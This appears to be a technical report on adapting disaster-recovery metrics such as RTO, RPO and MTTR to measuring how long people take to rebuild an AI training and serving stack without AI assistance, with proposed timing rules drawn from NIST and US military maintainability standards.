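# Measuring how long people need to rebuild an AI system: recovery time objectives and mean time to repair adapted to human reconstitution

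## What recovery metrics measure, and why apply them to people rebuilding AI systems

Disaster-recovery planning prepares an organisation to restore a computer system after a fire, a failed disk or an attack. Planners use three standard numbers, the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD), the recovery time objective (RTO) and the recovery point objective (RPO), to set limits on how long the organisation can go without a system and how much recent data it can lose. A fourth, the mean time to repair (MTTR), comes from maintenance engineering and is the average of observed repair times. Planners normally apply these numbers to equipment and data that somebody already knows how to restore. With some changes, the same numbers can describe the less familiar task of rebuilding an artificial intelligence (AI) system when people have no help from AI.

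### Restoring a copy and rebuilding from knowledge

People rebuilding an AI system have to rebuild its stack, which is the software and procedures that prepare data, train a model, evaluate it and serve it to users. In a stack for a language model, the data software gathers text, removes duplicates and low-quality material, and converts the rest into numbers. The training software spreads a very large calculation over many chips. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well, and it saves copies along the way because chips fail during long runs. Evaluation software tests the trained model, and serving software loads the weights onto machines and answers users' requests. Much of what makes a stack work is outside the code, in settings that somebody found by trial and error or in an engineer's memory of why the team dropped a data source.

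People can restore a backup of all this without understanding what is in it. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a sample checklist for recovering one file from tape, and none of the steps requires knowing what the file does. The team identifies the file and its date, finds the tape number in a log book, requests the tape if it is stored elsewhere, logs its arrival, puts it in the drive, starts the recovery, and tells the team leader when the file is back.

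People who rebuild a system from knowledge, rather than restore it from a copy, start with whatever has survived. That might be the raw data and some design notes, an old version of the code, or everything except the weights. They have to write what is missing, debug the result, and train again. A restoration fails when the copy is missing or damaged, but a rebuild can fail even with every document intact if none of the remaining people can follow them.

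In practice, the two jobs overlap. A team may restore a stack perfectly but find that it does not run on the replacement chips, and then somebody has to understand how it works. Backups also preserve faults. If a bug began corrupting the training data a month before anyone noticed, last night's backup contains both the bug and the corrupted data, and someone has to find the bug before the stack will work properly again.

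### Three tolerances: MTD, RTO and RPO

NIST's definitions are part of a business impact analysis, in which an organisation works out which of its activities depend on a computer system and how badly each would suffer without it. The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) applies to a business process, such as paying invoices. It is the total time for which the system's owner, or the official who authorises the system, will accept an outage of that process, taking every kind of harm into account. The recovery time objective (RTO) applies to a system resource, such as a server. It is the longest time the resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other resources, on the processes that depend on it and on the MTD becomes unacceptable.

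The RPO is the point in time before a disruption to which data must be recoverable. The handbook's main text defines it as the point to which data "can be recovered", given the latest backup, but its template and glossary use "must be recovered". Only the second wording states an objective in the ordinary sense, because it sets a standard for backups rather than describing the ones an organisation happens to have. This is also the sense that applies to rebuilds.

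In the handbook's template, Swanson and colleagues give the process of paying vendors' invoices an MTD of 72 hours, an RTO of 48 hours and an RPO of 12 hours. If the system fails at noon on Monday, the surviving data must run at least to midnight on Sunday night, the system must be up by noon on Wednesday, and the organisation must be paying invoices normally by noon on Thursday. Staff need the last 24 hours to re-enter and reprocess work that the outage lost or delayed, which is why the RTO must normally be shorter than the MTD. TechTarget's *Business impact analysis for business continuity* calls this period work recovery time and defines the MTD as the RTO plus the work recovery time. The RPO is not part of that sum, though a longer RPO leaves staff with more work to redo.

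Planners collect these figures through interviews, workshops and questionnaires with the people who own each process, not by measuring anything that has happened. In later guidance on the same kind of analysis, NIST also asks an organisation's leaders to state their appetite for risk as an input. An organisation can therefore set an RTO of 48 hours for a system that would take a fortnight to restore. Under the 2010 handbook, an organisation that cannot yet meet an RTO should write a plan of action with milestones if the MTD cannot be extended.

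Even so, one table in the template does not clearly separate targets from forecasts. The table lists recovery priorities and has a column headed "Recovery Time Objective", where the sample entry for a web server is "24 hours to rebuild or replace". The accompanying text describes the entries as the expected time for recovery after the worst case. Because the column mixes expected time with permitted time, a reader cannot tell whether the organisation has any margin between them.

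### NIST's worked analysis and its cost chart

The handbook also carries a fuller example, with times that it marks as notional. One information system supports four processes:

| Process | What an outage would do | MTD |
|---|---|---|
| Process invoices | Affect more than 1,000 staff | 72 hours |
| Create the budget | Harm the organisation's reputation with Congress | 36 hours |
| Respond to inquiries | Bring over 500 customer complaints | 36 hours |
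| Prepare a report | Lead media outlets to announce concerns | 30 hours |

Planners then trace which parts of the system each process needs. In the example, these are an application server, a web server, a database server and a set of desktop computers, with RTOs of 12, 24, 30 and 36 hours. The order of the reasoning matters more than the figures. Planners start from harm to the organisation, use it to set a tolerable outage for each process, and only then set objectives for the machines. A part that several processes share must be restored in time for the process with the shortest tolerable outage. Under the handbook's rule that the RTO is normally shorter than the MTD, the part with the 36-hour RTO could serve only invoice processing, because the other three processes tolerate 36 hours or less.

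The difficulty of repairing a machine affects the choice of recovery time through cost. Swanson and colleagues plot cost against the length of the disruption. One curve rises because the organisation loses more business the longer the outage lasts. The other falls because quick recovery is expensive. A mirrored system, a running duplicate that can take over at once, is at the expensive end of this second curve, while a tape backup, which takes much longer to bring into use, is at the cheap end. Swanson and colleagues call the point where the curves cross the cost balance point and treat it as the best choice of recovery time, which differs for every organisation.

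The point where the outage and recovery cost curves cross is only a rough guide to the best recovery time. Let *D(t)* be the cost of an outage lasting *t* hours and *R(t)* the cost of being able to recover in *t* hours. The curves cross where *D(t)* = *R(t)*, but the total *D(t)* + *R(t)* is lowest where a slightly longer outage adds as much cost as it saves on recovery. The two points coincide if *D* = *at* and *R* = *b*/*t*, for constants *a* and *b*. If *D* stays the same but *R* = *b*/*t*², the recovery time with the lowest total cost is about 26 per cent longer than the one at the crossing.

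Both methods on the falling curve keep a copy of the system. Spending more can make the copy more recent or quicker to start, but it doesn't provide people who could write the system again. An organisation could therefore spend heavily on these methods and still not know how long a rebuild would take.

### Mean time to repair

Maintenance engineers instead measure recovery by timing repairs. *Maintainability, Maintenance and Availability*, a text on reliability engineering, describes corrective maintenance as all the work that returns a failed system to operation, and quantifies it with the mean time to repair (MTTR). For *n* repairs that took times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the observed MTTR is (*t*₁ + … + *t*ₙ)/*n*. Repairs of 2, 3 and 7 hours give an MTTR of 4 hours. Repair time includes preparation, such as finding the right person, travelling and fetching tools. Preparation can take up much of the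 repair time when only a few people know the system.

Such an average is an estimate. NASA's *Mean Time to Repair Predictions* divides a repair into isolating the fault, taking the equipment apart, exchanging the faulty part, reassembling, aligning and checking. NASA states that the true mean can never be found exactly, but that an engineer can use a sample of repairs to estimate a range that contains it, such as 3.2 to 4.2 with 90 per cent confidence.

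The abbreviation MTTR is widely used but has no single settled meaning. Electropedia's *mean time to restoration* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, now expands it as "mean time to restoration" and marks "mean time to repair" as deprecated. Electropedia's *time to restoration* (2015) starts the interval at the moment of failure, or at detection if that moment is unknown. Electropedia's *mean repair time* (2015) defines a separate term for the time spent on the repair alone. The storage industry keeps the older name with the wider meaning. SNIA's *mean time to repair* covers the time from the failure to full working order, including the time to notice and respond. IADC's *Mean Time to Restoration* divides the whole interval into detecting the failure, waiting to start, repairing, and making the component available for service again. If a server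 fails at midnight, an engineer arrives at 8 a.m. and the repair takes an hour, one organisation can record an MTTR of nine hours and another an MTTR of one hour.

Engineers sometimes write an average repair time into a contract as a requirement. The US military specification *MIL-N-85005A(AS)*, for example, requires equipment to have a mean corrective time of 0.25 hours, and no more than 0.5 hours at the 95th percentile. Somebody then has to show that the equipment meets the requirement, and *MIL-STD-471A* (1973) provides test methods for doing so. PPI's *MIL STD- Definitions of Terms of Reliability and Maintainability* defines "achieved" as obtained as the result of measurement. In that sense, the MTTR in this report is an achieved value, because it averages the times of repairs that people have finished, while the MTD, RTO and RPO are values that somebody has decided on.

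### What NIST means by reconstitution

Contingency planners already use the word "reconstitution", but their sense is too narrow to cover a rebuild by people. A NIST contingency plan has three phases. Staff first activate the plan and notify the recovery teams. In the recovery phase, they get the system working again, possibly at another site or with temporary manual methods. In the third phase, reconstitution, they test the recovered system, return to normal operation and deactivate the plan. Testing typically means running the system at two sites at once until people trust the recovered one, and checking that the data are complete up to the last backup and that every function works. Afterwards, staff notify users, remove temporary arrangements, take a new full backup and document what went wrong.

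The related federal security control, CP-10, makes the same distinction. Open Security Architecture's *CP-10 System Recovery and Reconstitution* reproduces a version in which reconstitution follows recovery and returns systems to "fully operational states". An older version, in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CP-10 Information System Recovery and Reconstitution*, adds that reconstitution includes switching off any interim systems. Both versions and the 2010 handbook refer to "reconstitution objectives" alongside recovery time objectives (RTOs) and recovery point objectives (RPOs). Of these, the handbook's glossary defines only the RTO and the RPO.

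*Human reconstitution*, or a rebuild, means people restoring a working AI stack without AI help, from a stated set of surviving materials. This is broader than NIST's use of "reconstitution" because it covers the work NIST assigns to recovery as well as the testing NIST calls reconstitution. Under the handbook's guidance on CP-10, staff reinstall the software and load information from the most recent secure backup, but a rebuild may begin without either. In both senses of the term, the system is back only once it has passed its tests.

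Contingency planning offers a small precedent for requiring people to work unaided. In *Contingency Planning for Information Systems*, NIST's summary of the handbook, Radack (2010) recommends training staff until they can carry out their recovery roles "without aid of the planning document", because the plan they normally rely on may be out of reach for the first few hours.

### Why time people at all

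For most computer systems, a good backup and a trained team are enough for recovery, so people rarely ask who could write the system again. The question matters for AI stacks because AI laboratories report that AI now writes most of their code. People learn a system largely by writing and repairing it. If AI does more of both, the number of engineers who could rebuild the system can shrink while its backups stay intact, and neither the RTO nor the RPO would reflect the change. Staff may also depend on the same model for help in a crisis, so they would lose that help when the model fails. For example, an engineer at Anthropic who repairs Claude, the company's model, has to do it without Claude's help.

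There is a case for measuring rebuild time even if a total loss is unlikely. An organisation with several good backups and a contract with a second AI supplier would rarely have to rebuild anything from what its staff know, and hardly ever without AI. But a fault or a loss of trust might affect several AI systems at once. Engineers who could rebuild a component are also better placed to find faults in it and to judge whether a change proposed by an AI is sound. How much weight rebuild time deserves depends on which of these reasons matters to the organisation.

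MHA's *Rebuilding AI after a cyber event will be a massive operational challenge*, a commentary from an advisory firm, warns that an organisation may be unable to rebuild an AI system to its previous standard, and reports that this difficulty has already appeared in business interruption claims after cyber events. Even if an insurer pays up to the policy limit, the organisation may still struggle to restore its operations. The firm urges organisations to stress-test their AI and prepare contingency plans. This is an adviser's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that insured organisations do have trouble restoring AI systems in practice.

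There appears to be no established standard or published score for how long people take to rebuild an AI stack. The nearest official text is CP-10, which currently requires recovery and reconstitution within a period that each organisation sets for itself, consistent with its recovery objectives. An organisation can set that period for a web server from experience of replacing them, but for an AI stack that people must rebuild without AI, it would first have to attempt the rebuild.

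## Redefining each metric for a rebuild by people

To judge how long a team's rebuild attempt took, an organisation needs a target, a record of what the team started with, and an assessment of how well the rebuilt stack works. Planners can adapt the standard recovery metrics to supply much of this, but none of them measures the quality of the result.

| Recovery planning | Counterpart for a rebuild | Decided or measured |
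|---|---|---|
| MTD | The MTD, unchanged | Decided |
| RTO | Rebuild objective | Decided |
| MTTR | All observed times to reconstitute | Measured |
| RPO | Age of the surviving data and checkpoints | Measured |
| RPO | Rebuild point | Measured |
| None | Performance gap | Measured |

The first column shows established practice. The entries in the second column, except the MTD, were created for this task and have no official standing.

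### The rebuild objective and the observed times

The RTO carries over most directly. The *time to reconstitute* is the elapsed time from the start of a rebuild attempt until the rebuilt stack passes a test fixed in advance. The *rebuild objective* is the target for that time. Like an RTO, it should be based on the harm an outage would do, not on how quickly the team believes it can rebuild.

Some organisations mix how soon they need a system back with how soon they can restore it. Ohio State University refers its staff to NIST's definition of the RTO, then tells them to base the figure on how long the system takes to restore. Staff round up to the next value on a fixed list, so a system they can restore in 26 hours gets an RTO of 48 hours. If the university needs a system back within 12 hours and staff cannot restore it that fast, the recovery and business continuity teams have to resolve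 the mismatch. For a rebuild without AI, an RTO based on restoration time would be a guess until somebody had attempted the rebuild.

The MTTR needs more changes. Maintenance engineers can average repair times because they see many similar repairs, and nearly all of them succeed. Rebuilds of a whole stack would be rare and slow, and some teams would give up. Averaging only the finished attempts would make rebuilding look quicker than it is. The counterpart of the MTTR is therefore the full set of observed times, with unfinished attempts marked as such.

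### Why automatic restart times are a poor guide

Engineers who train large models already publish recovery times, sometimes under the same names. *FFTrainer* (2025), which presents software for restarting interrupted training runs, uses MTTR for the automatic process of detecting the fault, reconnecting the chips and reloading the saved state. Reconnecting 2,048 chips can take 1,000 seconds by itself. *TierCheck* (2026) defines recovery time as the time needed to load the latest checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and repeat the training steps done since.

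The resulting times are short. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that restarts the company's training runs. Once it had located a fault, the system took an average of 93 seconds to resume training after the most common type of error, and 57 seconds when engineers had stopped the run to change code or data. *PHOENIX* (2026) estimates about 30 seconds from measured recovery times and simulated failures, compared with 150 seconds plus repeated work for a conventional restart. *All is Not Lost* (2025) also reports about 30 seconds for recovering a failed section of a model without a checkpoint.

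None of these times includes people writing the stack. The code already exists, it was working before the fault, and somebody has already found good settings for it. ByteDance's system can also undo a faulty code change by restoring the previous version, but only if one exists.

Recovery takes much longer when somebody has to diagnose the fault. ByteDance's engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one stalled run by hand, and over eight hours of testing to find machines that were producing wrong results without any error message. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a training cluster with 504 chips, where median downtime was 1.9 hours in the four cases where automatic retries worked and 3.3 hours in 17 manual recoveries. The manual times ranged from 0 to 53 hours, largely because some failures happened at night or at weekends, so they partly measure how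 long a failed run waited for somebody to notice it. Four automatic cases are also too few for a firm comparison.

Eight of the 12 series of automatic retries in Lablup's records failed, mostly because of software or network faults that restarting could not fix. In one series, the software restarted the job 30 times without success. These failures are closer to a rebuild than the successful retries are, because a rebuild consists mostly of people finding out why something does not run.

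A widely used measure of training efficiency has the same limitation. *LayerCheck* (2026) defines the effective training time ratio as

training time / (training time + checkpointing time + recovery time).

Wan and colleagues report a ratio of up to 97 per cent over a three-month run on 9,600 chips. The ratio does not include the hours engineers spent writing the training software, so a company could keep the ratio at 97 per cent after the last person who understood that software had left.

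The restart software is also part of the stack. ByteDance's version has roughly 40,000 lines of code across its main parts. A team that lost its code would have to write a replacement, or train without one and lose more time to each fault. Published restart times are still useful for estimating how long the machines will need once people have finished their work.

### Splitting the RPO in two

For a restoration, the recovery point objective (RPO) sets only how recent the surviving data must be. A rebuild also depends on how recent a version people know how to build, which can be much older or newer than the data.

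The age of the surviving data and checkpoints is the easier of the two to find, because backup systems record it. Wan and colleagues cite intervals of 30 minutes, or 100 training steps, as typical for checkpoints in remote storage. In the *PHOENIX* scenario, a checkpoint every 5,000 steps means one about every 2.9 hours. ByteDance's system saves after every step, but it keeps those copies in the memory and on the disks of the training machines. They protect a run against a broken machine but would probably not survive the loss of the whole site. An organisation should therefore state the age of the newest copy that would survive the disaster it is planning for.

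The *rebuild point* is the newest version of the stack that people have shown they can rebuild. If that is the version of 1 March and today is 1 September, the rebuild point is six months old, even if the latest backup dates from last night. People may well be able to rebuild what the organisation has added since March, but nobody has shown it. The rebuild point's age is counted from the date of the version, so if a team finishes rebuilding the 1 March version on 1 June, the rebuild point is already three months old.

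The rebuild point records something people have done, unlike an RPO, which sets a requirement. An organisation that also wants a requirement can set a maximum age for the rebuild point, such as one year, and schedule rebuild attempts often enough to stay within it.

Calendar age is only a rough measure of what people might be unable to rebuild. If nobody changed the stack after 1 March, the version people rebuilt is still the current one. Most stacks change, including while a model is training. Across some 778,000 jobs over three months, ByteDance recorded 9,582 occasions when engineers stopped a training job to adjust its code or data. It would make sense to report how much code has been added or changed since the rebuild point, alongside the age of that point. A line count would also be imperfect, since one changed setting can matter more than a thousand lines of routine code.

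### The performance gap

A rebuilt stack may work but train or serve models more slowly than the original, or train a model that gives poorer answers. The *performance gap* therefore has two parts, speed and quality. The speed gap is 1 − *v*ᵣ/*v*ₒ, where *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rebuilt stack and *v*ₒ that of the original on the same chips. The quality gap is the difference between the two models' scores on the same evaluation. Training and serving need separate speed figures because a team could rebuild one well and the other badly.

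ByteDance's experience gives some idea of how large a speed gap might be. Its engineers began two large training runs with what Wan and colleagues call a naive version of the code and improved it during the runs. By the end, the code used the chips 1.25 times as efficiently in one run and 1.58 times in the other. The first versions therefore ran at about 80 and 63 per cent of the final speed, leaving speed gaps of 20 and 37 per cent. These engineers knew their system well and were not rebuilding it. A rebuild team might start further behind if it worked from old documents, or avoid much of the gap if it had good notes on the tuned version.

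Many of the faults behind a speed gap do not stop a run. Lablup describes several from the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. Correcting a mismatch of number formats in one part of the model made training 13.7 per cent faster. Processes competing for access to the data had stretched the start-up to more than eight hours. A team that had lost its records would have to notice and solve each problem again, and it might not notice one that only slowed training.

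Small trials can miss these faults. On the same cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. An organisation that rebuilds its stack on a few machines to save money may therefore measure a smaller gap than it would find at full scale.

A quality gap is harder to trace to its cause. *DAPO* (2025) reports that outside researchers were struggling to reproduce leading developers' results from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, because the developers had concealed important details. Those researchers could build systems that ran but had trouble getting the same results from them.

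Teams can also rebuild faster by accepting a larger gap. A team that stops as soon as the stack runs will record a shorter time than one that goes on to tune it. The acceptance test should therefore set a maximum gap, and anyone who publishes a time to reconstitute should report the gap with it.

### Starting conditions

A rebuild time needs to be reported with what the team had at the start, because ten days would be slow for restarting software that already works but remarkably fast for writing it from documents.

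Ordinary recovery times also depend on conditions that readers can easily overlook. Ohio State University tells staff to assume that power, the network and the central login system are available when they set an RTO. It notes that losing the staff who carry out recoveries would make recovery take longer than the documented time. A restoration plan can treat a shortage of knowledgeable staff as an exceptional case, but a rebuild measures what the available people know, so the shortage is part of the result.

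Four starting conditions cover the main possibilities. The comparison assumes that chips are available in all four and that the training data survive in the first three.

| What survives | What people have to do | What is likely to take longest |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except AI help | Install, run and repair the existing stack | Learning how unfamiliar parts work |
| Weights but not code | Write the software again | Writing and debugging |
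| Code but not weights | Train the model again | Machine time |
| Only papers and documents | Gather data, write the software and train | Rediscovering unrecorded details |

When everything survives except AI help, people have to install the stack on blank machines and get every part running. This may be easy for a well-kept stack, but it is harder if AI wrote much of the code and no one on the team has read it. Once the model is running, the team may be tempted to ask it for help with the rest, but then they would no longer be measuring human reconstitution.

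If the weights survive and the code does not, people can restore the service without retraining the model. To complete the stack, they still have to write the data and training software and run it long enough to show that it works. Outside engineers have done something close to restoring the service. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes using the team's own software to run a model on 96 chips. The model came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that publishes its models' weights. The team reports that its system matched the performance of DeepSeek's own. The project built on an existing framework and was not a timed trial without AI, so it suggests that the task is feasible but does not show how long a rebuild would take.

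"Weights" also needs a precise meaning. A file of weights is of little use to people who do not know how the model arranges them or who lack the table that converts text into numbers. Training software also stores other values, and Wan and colleagues note that with a common method these take up six times as much memory as the weights. Without these values, people can run the model but cannot resume training exactly where it stopped.

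When the code survives and the weights do not, most of the rebuild time goes to training the model again. Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters took 54 days to train on 16,384 chips, and a more skilled team could not have cut that to a week on the same machines. Two organisations with equally capable engineers could record very different times because one owns more chips. To compare the people, an evaluator would have to report machine time separately.

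The last condition leaves only papers and documents. Public papers may not be enough, given the omissions that *DAPO* reports. Internal documents should contain more, but people write them for colleagues who can ask about anything unclear, and no one can answer those questions after a loss that includes those colleagues.

In NIST's classification of alternate sites, Swanson and colleagues describe three common kinds of place where an organisation can recover a system. A cold site has space, power, cooling and telecommunications connections but no computers. A warm site has some or all of the equipment, and a hot site has all of it, together with support staff. Hot sites cost more to keep than cold sites but are ready sooner. A planner would need to know which kind of site the organisation had before promising a recovery in one day. For rebuilding an AI system, documents alone resemble a cold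 site, code or weights a warm one, and a complete stack a hot one.

The analogy with recovery sites fails in two ways. First, sites can be ranked by how close they bring an organisation to a working system, but surviving code and surviving weights have no fixed ranking. An organisation with many chips and few engineers would rather keep its code, while one with few chips and many engineers might prefer the weights. Second, an organisation can order the computers that a cold site lacks and ask the supplier for a delivery date, but nobody can say when engineers will understand why a training run keeps diverging.

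Several customers may have contracts for the same commercial recovery site, which may not have room for them all if one disaster hits many of them. An organisation that plans to hire outside engineers for a rebuild runs the same risk, because an AI failure that affects many companies would leave them competing for the same few people.

### From a tolerance to an objective

An organisation can derive its rebuild objective from the MTD by subtracting the time that people cannot shorten. This follows the handbook's rule that any extra processing after an outage must fit inside the MTD.

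Take an invented example, in which the owner of an AI stack sets an MTD of 336 hours, or two weeks. Retraining the model takes 120 hours, and the acceptance tests take 48. The time for human work is then

336 − 120 − 48 = 168 hours.

The rebuild objective is 168 hours of human work. An evaluator who times a whole attempt, including retraining and testing, compares the result with 336 hours instead.

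All 168 hours are working time only if people work in shifts round the clock. A team that kept office hours would work about 40 hours in the same week. But with shifts, each crew has to explain unfinished problems to the next, and a small organisation may not have enough qualified people for three crews.

The calculation also assumes that human work, retraining and testing happen one after another. Some engineers could write the serving software while the model trains, which would give them more than 168 hours for that part. However, the example sets aside no time for confirming that the stack is lost, calling people in or clearing the backlog afterwards. These steps would leave the team less time for rebuilding, and an outage starts to do harm before anyone begins to rebuild.

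Small changes to the invented example alter the answer considerably:

| Change to the example | Hours left for human work |
|---|---|
| None | 168 |
| The weights survive and the owner needs only the service back | 288 |
| Training is slower by a factor of 1.25 | 138 |
| Training is slower by a factor of 1.58 | 98 |
| The first training run fails at the end and the team repeats it | 48 |

The two factors for slower training are taken from the improvements that ByteDance's engineers made to their first versions, and are applied here to a team that has no time to tune its code. Slower training leaves people less time for their own work. Ordinary interruptions matter much less, because at ByteDance's ratio of 97 per cent, 120 hours of useful training would take about 124 hours in total. The failed run is the most serious case, because a mistake people make in an hour can waste five days of machine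 time. A sensible team would start with short trial runs, which would use some of the 168 hours.

### When an older model can stand in

The MTD depends on what users can do during the outage. If an older model survives and still runs, the organisation can offer a poorer service while people rebuild the current stack, so the system's owner can tolerate a longer wait.

If harm builds up at a steady rate and the older model prevents a share *f* of it, the tolerable outage grows from *MTD* to *MTD*/(1 − *f*). In the invented example, an older model that prevented half the harm would raise the tolerable outage from 336 to 672 hours. Retraining and testing would still take 168 hours, so people would have 504 hours for their work, three times as many as before. However, harm does not always build up steadily, since customers may put up with a poorer service for a week and leave in the second.

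An older model helps only if it survives the event that destroyed the current one. If the organisation has stopped trusting its model because of corrupted training data, an older model trained on the same data may be no better. If the code is lost, the older weights are unusable until somebody writes software to serve them. To rely on a substitute, an organisation would have to store it with its own software and start it up from time to time. It should also set two rebuild objectives, a longer one for when the substitute works and a shorter one for when it fails.

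### A proposal for chemical plants

The nearest published proposal appears to be *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is about whether operators could run a chemical plant without the AI that advises them or adjusts the controls. The post suggests a target for "time-to-safe-manual-control", such as having a unit stable within its prescribed limits 30 minutes after losing the AI. Plants would test the target in simulations or controlled drills. They would also have to show that they could operate for 72 hours without AI, within agreed margins of error.

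Like a rebuild objective, this target sets a time limit, requires a result that an observer can check, and bans AI. The post also specifies a starting condition. Operators would keep their control screens, alarms, diagrams, written procedures and maintenance logs, but would lose the AI's suggested settings, alarm sorting and equipment failure forecasts. This matches the condition in which everything survives except AI help.

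The post illustrates the idea with a high-pressure distillation column that AI has helped to run for three years. The AI begins to recommend more aggressive settings, the column oscillates, and the operators switch the AI off. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but the work could take considerably longer, partly because newer staff do not know the normal manual settings. The post presents the scenario as hypothetical, so it is a reason to run such drills but not evidence of how long operators would take.

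Operating a plant by hand is also a smaller task than rebuilding one. A target of 30 minutes is conceivable because the column, its instruments and its automatic shutdown system remain in place. An AI stack that has lost its code has no equivalent of manual control, so people have to write the software before they can operate anything.

The 72-hour requirement could still improve a rebuild test. The time to reconstitute ends when the stack passes its tests, but the stack may fail a day later if the first chip breaks and nobody has rebuilt the restart software. An organisation could require the rebuilt stack to run for a fixed period with only people maintaining it. In the invented example, the 48 hours of acceptance tests could include such a period, but a full 72 hours would reduce the time for human work by another day, to 144 hours.

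## Timing a rebuild: when the clock starts, stops and pauses

Comparing an attempt with the 168-hour rebuild objective requires rules for which hours count. The rules need to cover hours when engineers are waiting for chips, hours when machines run while the engineers sleep, and cases where a stack that looks finished needs more work a few days later. The US armed forces have long timed repairs under written rules, many of which suit a rebuild.

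### How the military times a repair

The Department of Defense's *Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation* (1973), or MIL-STD-471A, contains the timing rules and the methods for testing equipment against a contract's repair times. The test team preferably waits for faults to arise in normal operation. If too few would occur, the team creates some, for instance by fitting a defective part, and times technicians as they find and repair them.

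The technicians must have the training and skill level planned for the people who will do the job in service. They do not see the team insert the fault, and the work area must show only the normal signs of such a failure. The team keeps the necessary spares, tools and manuals out of sight, because a technician who saw a new amplifier on the bench would know which part had failed. The team makes its final choice of faults just before the trial.

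Observers record each element of the repair separately, along with the total delay. The test plan must set out the rules for delays in advance. Observers record the time technicians spend fetching tools, spares and manuals, but normally don't count it as repair time unless the equipment's design affects how long the fetching takes. All other working time counts unless the test team specifically excludes it.

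An evaluator can apply most of this to a rebuild. The team should be engineers who would be available after a real loss, which may exclude the company's best engineer. They should not learn what has survived until the attempt begins, and the materials should not point to the answer. A folder containing only the six files that need changing would do so, like the amplifier on the bench.

Rebuild timing has to treat mistakes differently from the military trial, because that trial judges equipment that a contractor is selling. Under the Department of Defense's standard, the test team may leave out time that technicians lose through their own errors, if the manuals, the contractor's training and the design were not to blame. If a manual proves inadequate, the team stops that part of the trial, discards the times, and repeats the task with a corrected manual. In a rebuild, the evaluator wants to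 measure the effects of mistakes and poor documents, and stopping the clock for them would hide some of the main reasons a rebuild is slow.

### The parts of an outage

An outage also contains hours when nobody is repairing anything. The Department of Defense's *Maintainability Prediction* (1966), the handbook numbered MIL-HDBK-472, gives a breakdown that amounts to

total downtime = initial delay + logistic time + repair time + final test time.

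Initial delay runs from when the equipment becomes available for repair until somebody starts work. Logistic time is the wait for replacement parts. Repair time consists of active repair and administrative time. Administrative time is whatever remains between the start and end of work on a fault. If a technician spends an hour ordering a part that takes two days to arrive, the hour is active repair and the two days are logistic time. Engineers still make similar distinctions. Within *maintenance time*, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary has separate terms for logistic delay, technical delay, fault correction and function checkout.

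Active repair includes the search for the fault, even the time technicians spend on parts that turn out to be sound. A rebuild team is likely to spend many hours this way. If an engineer spends two days rewriting the data software before discovering that the network was at fault, both days count as human work.

The Department of Defense's handbook also distinguishes two final tests, one to confirm that the technician has corrected the particular fault and one to confirm that the whole system works. In the handbook's method for predicting downtime, the whole-system test takes place only about half the time, a proportion based on observation. A rebuild should always include the whole-system test, because an engineer can show that new serving software loads a model and answers requests without showing that the rebuilt data and training software can produce a good model.

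The timing protocol below adapts these military rules to an AI stack. It is a proposal and has no official standing.

### Starting the clock

The clock could start when the stack fails, when the team receives the surviving materials, or when someone types the first command. The stack's owner cares most about the moment of failure, because the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) covers the whole outage. But in a planned trial the engineers are already at their desks, so a time measured from the failure would include an unrealistically short initial delay.

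Starting the clock at the first command works well for machines. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of speed tests for computer systems that train models. Timing begins when the system first accesses the training or validation data. The measured time excludes start-up checks, because these depend on the cluster's administrators and on how busy the cluster is.

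People usually begin by reading, and a clock that started at their first command would miss some of that time. *PaperBench* (2025) tests how well AI agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, and includes attempts by people for comparison. Their scores rose slowly in the first few hours, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper.

In a trial, it is therefore best to start the clock when the team receives the surviving materials. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) does the equivalent for AI, starting the clock when the agent receives its first instructions. The evaluator can record the delay before the handover separately, and measure it properly by occasionally calling a team in without warning.

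If some hours are not timed, teams have a reason to move work into them. MLPerf does not time the one-off conversion of data into a convenient format, but Mattson and colleagues report that its rules forbid entrants from moving training-related processing into that stage. A rebuild team that knew the date of its trial could write useful scripts the week before, so the evaluator should either keep the date secret or list any such scripts among the surviving materials.

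### Separate clocks for people, machines and waiting

To keep machine time separate, the evaluator needs three clocks. The human clock runs whenever anyone on the team is working, even if a model is training at the same time. The computing clock runs when only the machines are working, and the waiting clock runs when the team can do nothing until it gets hardware or access. If crews work in shifts day and night, the three readings add up to the elapsed time.

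In the invented example, suppose that one attempt takes 120 hours of human work, 30 hours of queueing for chips and 120 hours of training, one after another. The 48 hours of acceptance tests follow. The same attempt can produce several results:

| Hours counted | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | 120 | The work to compare with the 168-hour rebuild objective |
| Human work and queueing | 150 | The time before training could start |
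| Human work, queueing and training | 270 | The elapsed time until the stack was ready for testing |
| All of these and the acceptance tests | 318 | The elapsed time to compare with the 336-hour MTD |

Someone who compared 270 hours with the 168-hour objective would report a failure, although the team met the objective. Comparing only the human work with the objective suggests a margin of 48 hours, but the stack passed its tests just 18 hours before the MTD ran out. The other 30 hours went to queueing, which the calculation behind the objective left out.

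*PaperBench* instead had its human participants record their work hours on timesheets and include any hours their machines spent running experiments overnight. On that basis, the invented attempt would take 240 hours, made up of 120 hours of human work and 120 of training. This is a reasonable way to compare people with AI agents that run continuously, but it would not show whether a team was slow because of its chips or its engineers.

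An alternative is to let the clocks run independently. If the team in the invented example had done 40 of its 120 hours of work while the model trained, independent clocks would still show 120, 30 and 120 hours, a total of 270, although only 230 hours would have elapsed. With priority for human work, the clocks would show 120, 30 and 80 hours, which add up to the elapsed time. The computing clock would then leave out part of the training run, so the evaluator should also record the run's full length.

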